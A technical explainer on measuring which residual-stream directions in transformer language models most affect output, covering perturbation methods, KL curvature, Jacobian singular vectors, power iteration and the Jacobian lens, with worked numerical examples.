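# Finding the directions in a transformer's residual stream to which its output is most sensitive

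## What it means for a direction to be sensitive

A direction in a language model's internal activity is sensitive if a perturbation along it changes the model's output more than a perturbation of the same size along comparison directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reconstruct the computations inside trained neural networks, look for such directions as clues to what a network computes with. Measuring sensitivity requires choosing where in the network to perturb, how far, and what to count as a change in the output. Changing one of these choices can reverse the ranking of two directions.

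### From tokens to predictions

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and likens it to a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it.

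The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. It has 768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position for a given input, so in GPT-2 small it is a list of 768 numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into next-token probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

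The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special significance. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would not change the model's behavior. Examining the 768 coordinates one at a time is therefore not a promising way to find the meaningful directions.

### Pushing an activation

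The basic experiment runs the model twice on the same text. The first run is unmodified. In the second, the experimenter adds a vector to the activation at a chosen layer. The remaining layers then recompute everything from the altered value, including which earlier positions the attention blocks draw on. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the perturbation.

A sensitivity experiment is related to activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on another input. In a sensitivity experiment, the replacement activations are usually artificial, and there may be no text that produces them. Attention in later layers can also carry the perturbation to later tokens, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) notes, so perturbing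 only the last position is a different experiment from perturbing every position.

The simpler of the two common perturbations is additive:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here x is the original activation, d is the unit vector giving the direction, and α is the length of the perturbation. Whether a given α is large depends on how far apart real activations are. At the input to layer 6 of GPT-2 small, two real activations are about 82 units apart on average (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*). A perturbation of length 5 is therefore small there, while one of length 80 moves the activation roughly as far as switching to a different piece of text would.

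Addition generally changes the length of the activation as well as its direction. That complicates comparisons, because the blocks of a modern transformer rescale their input to a standard size before they use it. A long added vector therefore also shrinks the share of everything that was there before. The norm-matched version avoids the change in length by rotating the activation toward d:

$$x' = \cos(\theta)\,x + \sin(\theta)\,\lVert x\rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert}$$

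The vector d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to x, and θ is the angle of rotation. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) used both methods in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, calling them "straight" and "sphere". Rotation moves the activation a distance of 2‖x‖ sin(θ/2), which is close to ‖x‖θ for small θ in radians.

Rotation also multiplies the original activation x by cos θ, so only half of x remains at 60 degrees and none at 90 degrees. A large rotation therefore removes much or all of x as well as adding a new component. Rotation also ignores any part of d that runs along x, whereas addition keeps it. The two methods should agree for small pushes at right angles to x, but they may not agree elsewhere.

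### Reading the effect

The most common measure of the effect is the KL divergence between the original next-token probabilities P and the perturbed ones Q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and has no upper limit. If the model originally gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the perturbation changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.51 in natural logarithms. It covers the whole vocabulary, so it is a natural choice when nobody knows beforehand what a direction does. It gives little weight to tokens that were very unlikely under the original distribution P, unless they gain so much probability that the likely tokens lose some of theirs.

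A raw logit has an arbitrary baseline, since adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Experimenters therefore often take the difference between two logits, such as those for "Paris" and "Rome". This difference measures one contrast and misses a perturbation that raises or lowers both logits equally. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probability for many purposes, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of metric affects which token positions look important.

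Sensitivity can also be measured by how far the perturbation moves the activation at a late layer, as either a Euclidean (L2) distance or a change of angle. This captures internal changes that the next-token probabilities may not reflect. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) similarly notes that two rewrites of a prompt can both move the internal activations far while only one changes the answer. A direction that scores high on late-layer distance but low on KL divergence may carry information that matters for a later token or that the remaining steps discard.

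### Small pushes and large ones

Plotting the effect against the size of the perturbation gives a response curve, and a sensitivity score summarizes that curve in one number. An experimenter can fix the length of the perturbation and measure the effect, or fix the effect and find the length or angle needed to produce it. In the second case, a lower number means a more sensitive direction. Heimersheim and Mendel used the angle at which the KL divergence passes 0.5, roughly the change in the two-token example above. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use a "plateau-breaking angle", the smallest rotation that takes a late-layer distance over a threshold.

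The remaining option is the slope of the curve at zero, which gives the effect per unit of length for a vanishingly small push. This slope measures local sensitivity, while the other scores measure finite sensitivity. The main advantage of local sensitivity is that it takes less compute. For a single output quantity, one backward pass through the network yields the gradient, which gives the slope in every direction at once, whereas finite sensitivity needs a new forward pass for every direction and every length. For example, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes the gradient of the difference between two answer options' logits. This gradient points in the direction that raises the preference for one option fastest, to first order.

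KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at the unperturbed activation, so if it is smooth there, its slope is zero in every direction, including those to which the model is very sensitive. Local sensitivity therefore has to be measured by curvature. For tiny perturbations, KL divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's length, and the curvature determines how fast it grows in each direction.

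Local and finite sensitivity can rank two directions differently. Suppose direction A changes a late-layer distance by 2α and direction B changes it by α²/10.

| Length α | Effect along A | Effect along B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 80 | 160 |

A has four times the effect of B at length 5, but B has twice the effect of A at length 40. The ranking also depends on the effect chosen if we compare the lengths needed to reach it. A reaches an effect of 10 at length 5, before B does at length 10, but B reaches an effect of 90 at length 30, before A does at length 45. The slopes at zero are 2 for A and 0 for B, so a search using only these gradients would never find B. Both curves are exact, so the scores disagree because they describe different parts of the curves, not because of noise.

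Real networks can easily produce curves like B's. Many artificial neurons output zero, or close to it, until their input crosses a threshold, so a push that starts well below the threshold has little effect until it reaches it. Evidence also suggests that real activations sit on activation plateaus, regions where perturbations barely change the output. The slope on a plateau is a poor guide to how the output changes past the edge. The opposite failure occurs when a token's probability is already close to one, because pushing it higher barely changes the output, however strongly the direction favors that token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists such saturation among the known problems of using gradients to judge importance.

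Each of these scores is for one activation in one context. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the same vector can have a large effect after one sentence and almost none after another. Calling a direction sensitive in general therefore requires summarizing its effects over many contexts, and the choice of summary can change the ranking again. Suppose one direction has an effect of 0.1 in nine contexts and 4.1 in a tenth, while a second has an effect of 0.3 in all ten. The first has the higher mean (0.5 against 0.3) but the lower median (0.1 against 0.3). Lee and Heimersheim average over about two million tokens, assuming that functionally important directions will have larger effects on average, though they concede that a mean may oversimplify. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the median over 30 contexts. A direction that matters only in legal text, for example, would rank higher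 by the mean than by the median.

### Candidate directions

Most of the directions that researchers test are candidates for features. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Nobody has an agreed definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered several and declined to commit to one. They did set out the idea that features correspond to directions in activation space, now known as the linear representation hypothesis. On this view an activation is approximately a sum,

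$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) says how strongly that feature is active. At the token "Canada", to borrow an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, the sum might include directions for "country", "North America" and "starts with C".

The hypothesis holds for many features but not all. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. Counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week on a circle, are evidence against the strong version. Because the weak version is hard to refute, Lee, Canby and colleagues question whether it should be called a hypothesis.

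If features are directions, a network may hold more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Representing features along such a larger set of directions is called superposition. It causes interference, because each active feature looks like a faint activation of many others, but the interference is tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that, under this condition, the number of linear features one layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

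Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition. An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of vectors, using only a few for each:

$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

The first equation, the encoder, computes the values a of the SAE's hidden units, called latents. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The second equation, the decoder, adds up dictionary vectors in proportion to those values. These vectors are the columns of W_dec, and each one is the decoder direction of one latent. L0 is the average number of latents active for one activation. Whoever trains the SAE sets L0, directly or through a penalty, and the choice affects the decoder directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE with too low an L0 can rebuild activations more accurately by blending features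 that tend to occur together, which makes its decoder directions mixtures of those features.

A contrastive direction needs no dictionary, but someone has to name the concept in advance. The experimenter writes pairs of prompts that differ in that concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", records the activations, and averages the differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left(x_i^{+} - x_i^{-}\right)$$

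P is the number of pairs. Dividing the result by its length gives a unit direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this averaged version, called contrastive activation addition, and an earlier one that uses a single pair. Averaging reduces accidental differences between individual prompts, but not differences that run through the whole set. Gao and colleagues give the example of multiple-choice prompts in which option C always means "expected", so the resulting direction could represent either the concept or just the letter C.

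### Why sensitivity might reveal features

Contrastive directions and standard SAEs are both derived from activations, without testing whether the rest of the network uses the directions they produce. An SAE could learn a regularity in the data that has no effect on later layers. Sensitivity measures how those layers respond to a direction. It also needs no labeled examples of the concept, which is why Heimersheim and Mendel proposed it as a source of evidence about SAE features that does not depend on a dataset.

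A theoretical argument also links sensitivity to features. If a network computes with features in superposition, interference will build up from layer to layer unless something suppresses it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim infer that such a network should damp perturbations along generic directions but not along feature directions. If they are right, an unusually sensitive direction is a candidate feature.

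The inference is weaker in reverse. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post objected that much the same pattern should appear in any network that represents concepts linearly and behaves correctly, with or without superposition. Heimersheim answered that the results still seemed to require some form of error correction, but granted that it need not be the form their theory described. A direction can also be sensitive for less interesting reasons. A vector that lines up with the unembedding of a common word can raise that word's probability without any later layer using it. A large enough push can also move the activation to a point that no real text would produce, and the output may then change only because the later layers are handling an input unlike anything in training.

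## The mathematics of gradients, Jacobians and singular vectors

When a perturbation is small enough, the layers after it act almost like a linear map, so linear algebra gives the most sensitive direction without a search through candidates. That direction depends on whether the effect is measured as a single number, a vector or a change in a probability distribution.

### A single number: the gradient

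Take one number that the model computes from the activation x, such as the logit for "Paris", and call it f(x). Its gradient g lists its partial derivatives, one for each coordinate of x. For a unit vector d and a small length α,

$$f(x+\alpha d) \approx f(x) + \alpha\, g\cdot d$$

For a unit vector d, the dot product g·d equals ‖g‖ times the cosine of the angle between g and d. It reaches its maximum, ‖g‖, when d points along g, so the most sensitive direction is the normalized gradient g/‖g‖. For example, if the residual stream had two dimensions and g were (3, 4), the most sensitive direction would be (0.6, 0.8). To first order, a push of length 0.1 in that direction would raise f by 0.5, the same push along the first coordinate would raise f by 0.3, and a push along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to g, would leave f unchanged.

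*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to the input token embeddings and uses ‖g‖ to score how much each token influences a prediction.

A small step along the gradient changes the output much more than a step of the same size in a random direction, whatever the model has learned. If g is the gradient and d is an isotropic random unit vector in n dimensions, the root-mean-square value of g·d is ‖g‖/√n. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, that is about 1/28 of the change from a unit step along the gradient. A gradient that changes its own logit 28 times as much as a typical random direction is therefore not evidence of special structure.

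### A vector: right singular vectors

Suppose the quantity of interest is a whole vector, such as the activation at a later layer or the full list of logits. Each entry has its own gradient, and stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian J. A small push αd changes the output by about αJd, so the most sensitive direction is the unit vector that makes Jd longest. Its squared length is

$$\lVert Jd\rVert^2 = d^\top J^\top J\, d$$

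The matrix JᵀJ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular unit eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, with eigenvalues σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ … ≥ 0. Writing d as a combination of them with coefficients cᵢ turns the squared length into

$$\lVert Jd\rVert^2 = \sum_i c_i^2\,\sigma_i^2, \qquad \sum_i c_i^2 = 1$$

This is a weighted average of the σᵢ², so it cannot exceed σ₁², and it reaches σ₁² when d is v₁. The vectors vᵢ are the right singular vectors of J, and the σᵢ are its singular values. A push along vᵢ moves the output along uᵢ, the corresponding left singular vector, by σᵢ times the size of the push. The vector v₂ has the largest effect among directions perpendicular to v₁, and so on. If J has only one row, v₁ is the normalized gradient again, up to its sign.

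The same formula gives the expected squared effect of an isotropic random direction, which is the sum of the σᵢ² divided by n. Comparing σ₁² with this baseline shows how unevenly the layers respond to different directions.

The singular vectors are perpendicular by definition. Features in superposition are not, so a singular vector may be a blend of several features even if the later layers respond only to features. There are also at most n singular vectors, which is too few to give each feature its own if there are more features than dimensions.

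### KL divergence: curvature in place of slope

Since KL divergence has zero slope at the unperturbed activation, local sensitivity depends on its second-order term. Let z be the logits, p the original probabilities and Δ the change in the logits. Softmax gives log pᵢ = zᵢ − A(z), where A(z) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives, with no approximation so far,

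$$\mathrm{KL} = A(z+\Delta) - A(z) - \sum_i p_i\,\Delta_i$$

The derivative of A with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ, so the first-order part of A(z + Δ) − A(z) cancels the last term exactly. The second derivatives of A form the matrix

$$F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This leaves KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ. With J now the Jacobian of the logits, Δ is about αJd, and so

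$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, d^\top J^\top F J\, d$$

The most sensitive direction is the top eigenvector of G = JᵀFJ. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues show that G needs only the network's slope, J, and not its curvature. The curvature changes Δ by an amount of order α², and because KL is quadratic in Δ, this changes KL only at order α³.

This idea was applied to classifiers before language models. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) computed the top eigenvector of the KL curvature to find the small input change that most alters a classifier's output distribution, then trained the classifier to keep its output stable under that change. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) treats each eigenvalue as a measure of robustness along its eigenvector. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the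 matrix to the residual stream of transformers. They compute the Jacobian only up to the final activation and absorb the unembedding into F, which gives the same G.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the approximation at three depths in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of actual to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The formula is therefore sound for small perturbations of real models, though it can be off by about a fifth.

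The expression ΔᵀFΔ is also the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. That is why KL ignores a uniform shift of the logits and gives little weight to very unlikely tokens. With only two tokens, of probability p and 1 − p, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)^2$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has probability 0.99. The same small change in the logits produces about 25 times less KL in the second case, which is another case of saturation.

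G can also help someone steer a model to raise one score while disturbing the rest of the prediction as little as possible. Moving along the score's gradient, q, raises it with the shortest step, but Wang and colleagues prove that the least disturbing direction, to second order, is G⁺q, where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G. Multiplying q by G⁺ turns it toward directions in which the output is insensitive. On GPT-2 small, their method caused less unwanted change than the same procedure without G in 80% of comparisons, with a median ratio of 1.3.

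### An example in which the measures disagree

Suppose a model has two tokens in its vocabulary, each with probability one half, and a two-dimensional residual stream. Let the Jacobian of the logits be

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 50 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The right singular vectors are (1, 0), with singular value √50 ≈ 7.07, and (0, 1), with singular value √2 ≈ 1.41. By the size of the change in the logits, (1, 0) is five times as sensitive. But it raises both logits by 5 per unit of length, which leaves the probabilities exactly as they were. The direction (0, 1) raises one logit by 1 and lowers the other by 1, so it does change the prediction. With these probabilities,

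$$F = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & -\tfrac14 \\ -\tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = J^\top F J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top eigenvector of G is (0, 1), and (1, 0) has an eigenvalue of zero.

Gradients can be misleading in the same way. The gradient of the first token's logit is the first row of J, (5, 1), which is nearly parallel to (1, 0). The gradient of the difference between the two logits is (0, 2), which is parallel to (0, 1). The table gives the effects of a push of length 1, assuming the logits are exactly linear in the activation.

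| Direction | Where it comes from | Length of logit change | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Top right singular vector of J | 7.07 | 0 |
| (0.98, 0.20) | Gradient of the first logit | 6.94 | 0.019 |
| (0, 1) | Gradient of the logit difference; top eigenvector of G | 1.41 | 0.434 |

Subtracting the average logit change from each column of J would fix this example by removing any uniform shift. It would not be enough for a real vocabulary, because the centered Jacobian still weights every token equally. Its singular vectors are guaranteed to match the eigenvectors of G only when the model gives all tokens the same probability, which a trained model hardly ever does.

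The example also shows where the quadratic formula stops working. For a push of length α along (0, 1), the exact KL divergence is log cosh α.

| Length α | Quadratic estimate | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 2.31 |

The estimate is nearly twice the true value at length 3, even though the logits here respond linearly, so softmax alone causes the error. In a real network, the layers are also nonlinear.

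Sensitivity can also be measured by the Euclidean change in the probabilities, which *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses to estimate how stable a prediction is. The Jacobian of the probabilities is FJ. In the two-token example, this measure gives the same direction as KL, but in a larger vocabulary it gives unlikely tokens less weight than KL does. When summed over all directions at the final activation, the KL curvature weights each token by its probability, while the squared change in probabilities weights it by the probability squared. A token with probability 0.01 therefore has 1/50 the weight of a token with probability 0.5 under KL, and 1/2,500 under the other measure.

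These measures differ in how they treat the output, but their results also depend on how we measure length in the residual stream. Picozzi points out that a linear change of coordinates can leave a model's behavior intact while altering the Euclidean distances between its activations. Suppose J = diag(3, 1), so the first coordinate is more sensitive. If we store the second coordinate at a tenth of its former size and make the weights that read it ten times larger, the model behaves the same, but J becomes diag(3, 10) and the second coordinate is now more sensitive. Measuring the output change with KL does not remove this dependence, because d still has unit Euclidean length. The choice of length is less arbitrary in an actual transformer, since the normalization layers compute something close to a Euclidean length.

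### Finding singular vectors without building the Jacobian

The Jacobian between two layers of Llama-3-8B, which has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, has nearly 17 million entries at a single token position. Building it takes thousands of passes through the layers. Power iteration finds the leading right singular vectors with far fewer:

1. Run the model on the text, and pick a random unit vector v at the source layer.
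2. Compute Jv, the first-order change that v causes at the target layer. This is a Jacobian-vector product.
3. Compute Jᵀ(Jv), which carries that change back to the source layer. This is a vector-Jacobian product.
4. Divide the result by its length to get a new v, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is an ordinary backward pass. Step 2 requires forward-mode differentiation, a second backward pass through the first, or a finite difference, which means moving the activation a small distance along v and dividing the resulting change at the target by that distance.

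The procedure works because each round multiplies v by JᵀJ. If the starting vector has coefficients cᵢ along the right singular vectors, then after k rounds, before rescaling, it has become

$$(J^\top J)^k v = \sum_i \sigma_i^{2k}\, c_i\, v_i$$

The component along v₁ grows fastest. Each round multiplies the relative size of the v₂ component, compared with the v₁ component, by (σ₂/σ₁)². In the two-token example that factor is 2/50, so a vector that starts halfway between the two directions is within about 2.3 degrees of (1, 0) after one round. If the top two singular values were 1 and 0.95, the factor would be about 0.90, and cutting the v₂ component to a hundredth of its initial relative size would take 45 rounds.

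The number of rounds needed depends on the purpose. Miyato and colleagues found one round sufficient for their training method, and *JIVE* (2026), which uses singular vectors to make a generative model's samples more varied, also uses one. Both methods need only a direction made up mostly of the most sensitive ones. Comparing v₁ with a sparse autoencoder's decoder direction requires an accurate estimate of v₁, which may take more rounds.

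Power iteration can pass standard checks without finding the right direction. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports 10 rounds of power iteration on 1,100 cases, of which 98.6% met a convergence test based on the change in σ₁. The length of Jᵀu₁, which should equal σ₁, was within 1.3% of it. Both are good checks on the singular value, but they cannot confirm the direction, because every mixture of v₁ and v₂ passes them if σ₁ and σ₂ are nearly equal. In that case only the plane containing v₁ and v₂ is well determined, and it is better to report the plane than to interpret either vector.

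To find several singular vectors, block power iteration updates k vectors at once. They would otherwise all drift toward v₁, so the algorithm makes them perpendicular again after each round. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) gives a version for image generators that does this with a QR decomposition, a standard method for making a set of vectors perpendicular. The last step diagonalizes a k × k matrix to separate the individual singular vectors within the space these vectors span.

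Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, report that computing the singular vectors takes roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of source and target layers, presumably counting a batch of all k vectors as one pass. This is few enough that they could compute singular vectors for every pair of layers in a model. They used the vectors for steering. Their method is related to MELBO, which optimizes a perturbation of fixed size, but needs less compute.

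The KL version also multiplies the logit change a = Jv by F between steps 2 and 3. F has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, but the product can be computed without building it, by subtracting the probability-weighted average of a from every entry of a and then multiplying each result by its token's probability. For 8-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues shortened the calculation further by keeping only the thousand or so tokens with most of the probability.

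Power iteration cannot determine the sign of a singular vector v, because −v is also a singular vector and the quadratic formula gives both the same KL divergence. For a push of finite size, the actual KL can differ a good deal between the two signs. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a push changes the difference between their logits by 2. The KL is 0.11 if the push makes the more likely token even more likely and 0.29 if it makes that token less likely, while the quadratic formula gives 0.18 for both. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) therefore recommends computing the actual KL for both signs and keeping the larger, which takes two forward passes.

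### Averaging over contexts

To find a direction that is sensitive across many contexts, researchers can average either J or JᵀJ. The results can be entirely different. Suppose that

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

in two equally common contexts. The direction (1, 0) has three times the effect of (0, 1) in both. But the average of the Jacobians is diag(0, 1), in which (1, 0) has no effect at all, because its effects have opposite signs and cancel. The average of JᵀJ is diag(9, 1), which ranks (1, 0) first.

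For any direction d, writing E for the average over contexts, the two are related by

$$E\lVert Jd\rVert^2 = \lVert E[J]\,d\rVert^2 + E\lVert Jd - E[J]\,d\rVert^2$$

The left side is the average squared effect, which comes from averaging JᵀJ. The first term on the right is the squared effect under the average Jacobian, and the second is the variation in the effect between contexts. Averaging J discards that variation. For (1, 0) the identity is 9 = 0 + 9, and for (0, 1) it is 1 = 1 + 0.

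The average Jacobian became prominent through Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which uses it in a tool called the Jacobian lens. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) expresses the top singular value of this average as the maximum, over directions, of a product of three quantities: the average size of the direction's effect, the consistency of that effect across contexts, and its consistency across later token positions, which the lens also averages over. Both consistency factors lie between 0 and 1, so a direction with a large but inconsistent effect can rank below one with a modest, consistent effect.

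To test this, Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers on synthetic sequences with three hidden states. A key token determined whether the model should read each observation of a state as given or reversed. The reversal happened half the time for one state, one time in eight for another and never for the third. The average Jacobian ranked the three states by consistency, as the theory predicts. However, the half-reversed state was far more consistent in the transformers than in the mathematically optimal predictor, so a network may represent its inputs in a way that avoids some of the expected cancellation.

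Cancellation is desirable when the aim is to raise one token's logit across many contexts, since a direction that raises it in half of them and lowers it in the rest is useless. By linearity, the average of the gradients is the gradient computed from the average Jacobian. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) notes that the lens therefore gives the exact direction of steepest average increase for a token, to first order. For finding directions that have a large effect of any kind, the right matrix to average is JᵀJ, or G if the effect is measured by KL divergence.

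Power iteration also works for that average. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) stacks the Jacobians of a batch of images into one tall matrix and runs power iteration on it. Multiplying the transpose of that matrix by the matrix itself gives the sum of the separate JᵀJ matrices. Picozzi averages the KL version over reference prompts to build steering vectors that carry over to new prompts. However, averaging squares gives extreme contexts even more influence than a plain mean does. A direction that multiplies a push by 30 in one context out of 100, and has no effect in the others, has an average square of 9. It ranks above a direction that multiplies a push by 3 in the other 99 contexts, whose average square is 8.91.

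### What normalization does to a push along the activation

RMSNorm is a common form of the rescaling that transformer blocks apply to their input. Leaving out learned scale factors and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rescaled activation and its Jacobian are

$$N(x) = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}, \qquad J_N = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I - \hat{x}\hat{x}^\top\right)$$

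where x̂ is x divided by its length and I is the identity matrix. The bracket removes whatever part of a perturbation runs along x. The factor in front divides the rest by the length of x, so the same push has half the effect on an activation twice as long.

The activation x = (3, 4) has length 5. Adding a vector of length 1 along x gives (3.6, 4.8), which points in the same direction, so the normalized output doesn't change. Adding (−0.8, 0.6), which also has length 1 but is perpendicular to x, turns the activation by about 11 degrees.

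A push along x can still affect the prediction, because the residual stream carries the unnormalized activation forward, and lengthening that activation makes whatever later blocks add to it smaller by comparison. Suppose a block responds to x = (3, 4) by adding (4, −3), for a total of (7, 1). If x is doubled, the block's input after normalization is the same, so it again adds (4, −3), but the total is now (10, 5). This total points 18 degrees away from (7, 1), so later blocks receive a different input even after normalization.

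After the last layer, there are no further layer outputs to dilute, so a push along the activation just before the final normalization doesn't change the prediction unless it is a backward push long enough to reverse the activation. Just after that normalization, the same kind of push multiplies every logit by a common factor, which makes the model more or less confident without changing the ranking of the tokens. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues use the length of the activation at this point as a measure of the model's confidence. A Jacobian that stops before the final normalization therefore includes growth along the final activation, which the normalization then removes.

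GPT-2 uses an older form, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Adding the same number to all 768 coordinates of its residual stream therefore has no effect on any block or on the prediction, however large the number is. The added vector still reaches the last layer unchanged, so the Euclidean distance measured there equals the vector's full length. This is a real counterpart of the two-token example, because moving in this direction changes the Euclidean distance but not the KL divergence.

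Norm-matched perturbations use only directions perpendicular to x. Power iteration can be restricted to these directions by subtracting the component along x from the starting vector and from the result of every round. It then finds the rotation of x to which the output is locally most sensitive.

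## Jacobians measured in trained language models

In the Jacobians that researchers have measured in trained language models, small perturbations along a few directions change the last layer far more than perturbations along a typical random direction, especially when they are made early in the network. The size of the measured difference depends on the kind of Jacobian. Some studies average the Jacobian over many texts, and one holds parts of the network fixed while differentiating.

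### The Jacobian lens

The best-known measurement is the averaged Jacobian behind the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading off which words an activation disposes a model to say. For layer ℓ, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it as

$$J_\ell = E_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here h_{ℓ,t} is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_{final,t′} is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average is over t, t′, and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is one square matrix per layer, which predicts how a small change at that layer will shift the final activations on average.

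Multiplying this matrix by the unembedding matrix gives one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction in the residual stream at layer ℓ. Ignoring the final normalization, the row for "basketball" is the average gradient of that token's logit at the current or later positions. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the rows cannot all be perpendicular, and together they may span the whole residual stream.

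In practice the vectors do not always spread out that far. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model that Anthropic's researchers studied, the vectors for the early layers lie mostly in a small subspace. About a third of the way through the network they spread out to cover most of the dimensions, and they spread out further in the last few layers. Changing the activations at an early layer can therefore move the logits in fewer independent ways, on average, than changing them at a late layer. Cancellation between contexts may explain part of the difference.

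### Larger interventions along the lens vectors

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the activation, so the large interventions in the same work test these directions separately. In one experiment, the researchers prompted the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They built a vector for each concept without using the Jacobian, by recording the activation before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a positive combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

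Next they rescaled both parts of the concept vector to the same magnitude and used each to swap the model's chosen item for another. The new item was among the model's five most likely outputs on 59% of trials with the lens part and on 5% with the remainder. Because the two perturbations differed only in direction, this is good evidence that the first-order directions also matter for larger perturbations. But the experiment counts how often the model outputs a particular word, and the lens vectors are defined as the directions that raise the logits of particular words.

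A second, less circular experiment used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete this, a model has to work out "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers again derived vectors for such intermediate concepts without the lens and swapped one concept for another. Swapping only the lens part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping only the remainder, which held at least 85% of the variance, did so on 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped later layers from rebuilding the concept along the lens vectors.

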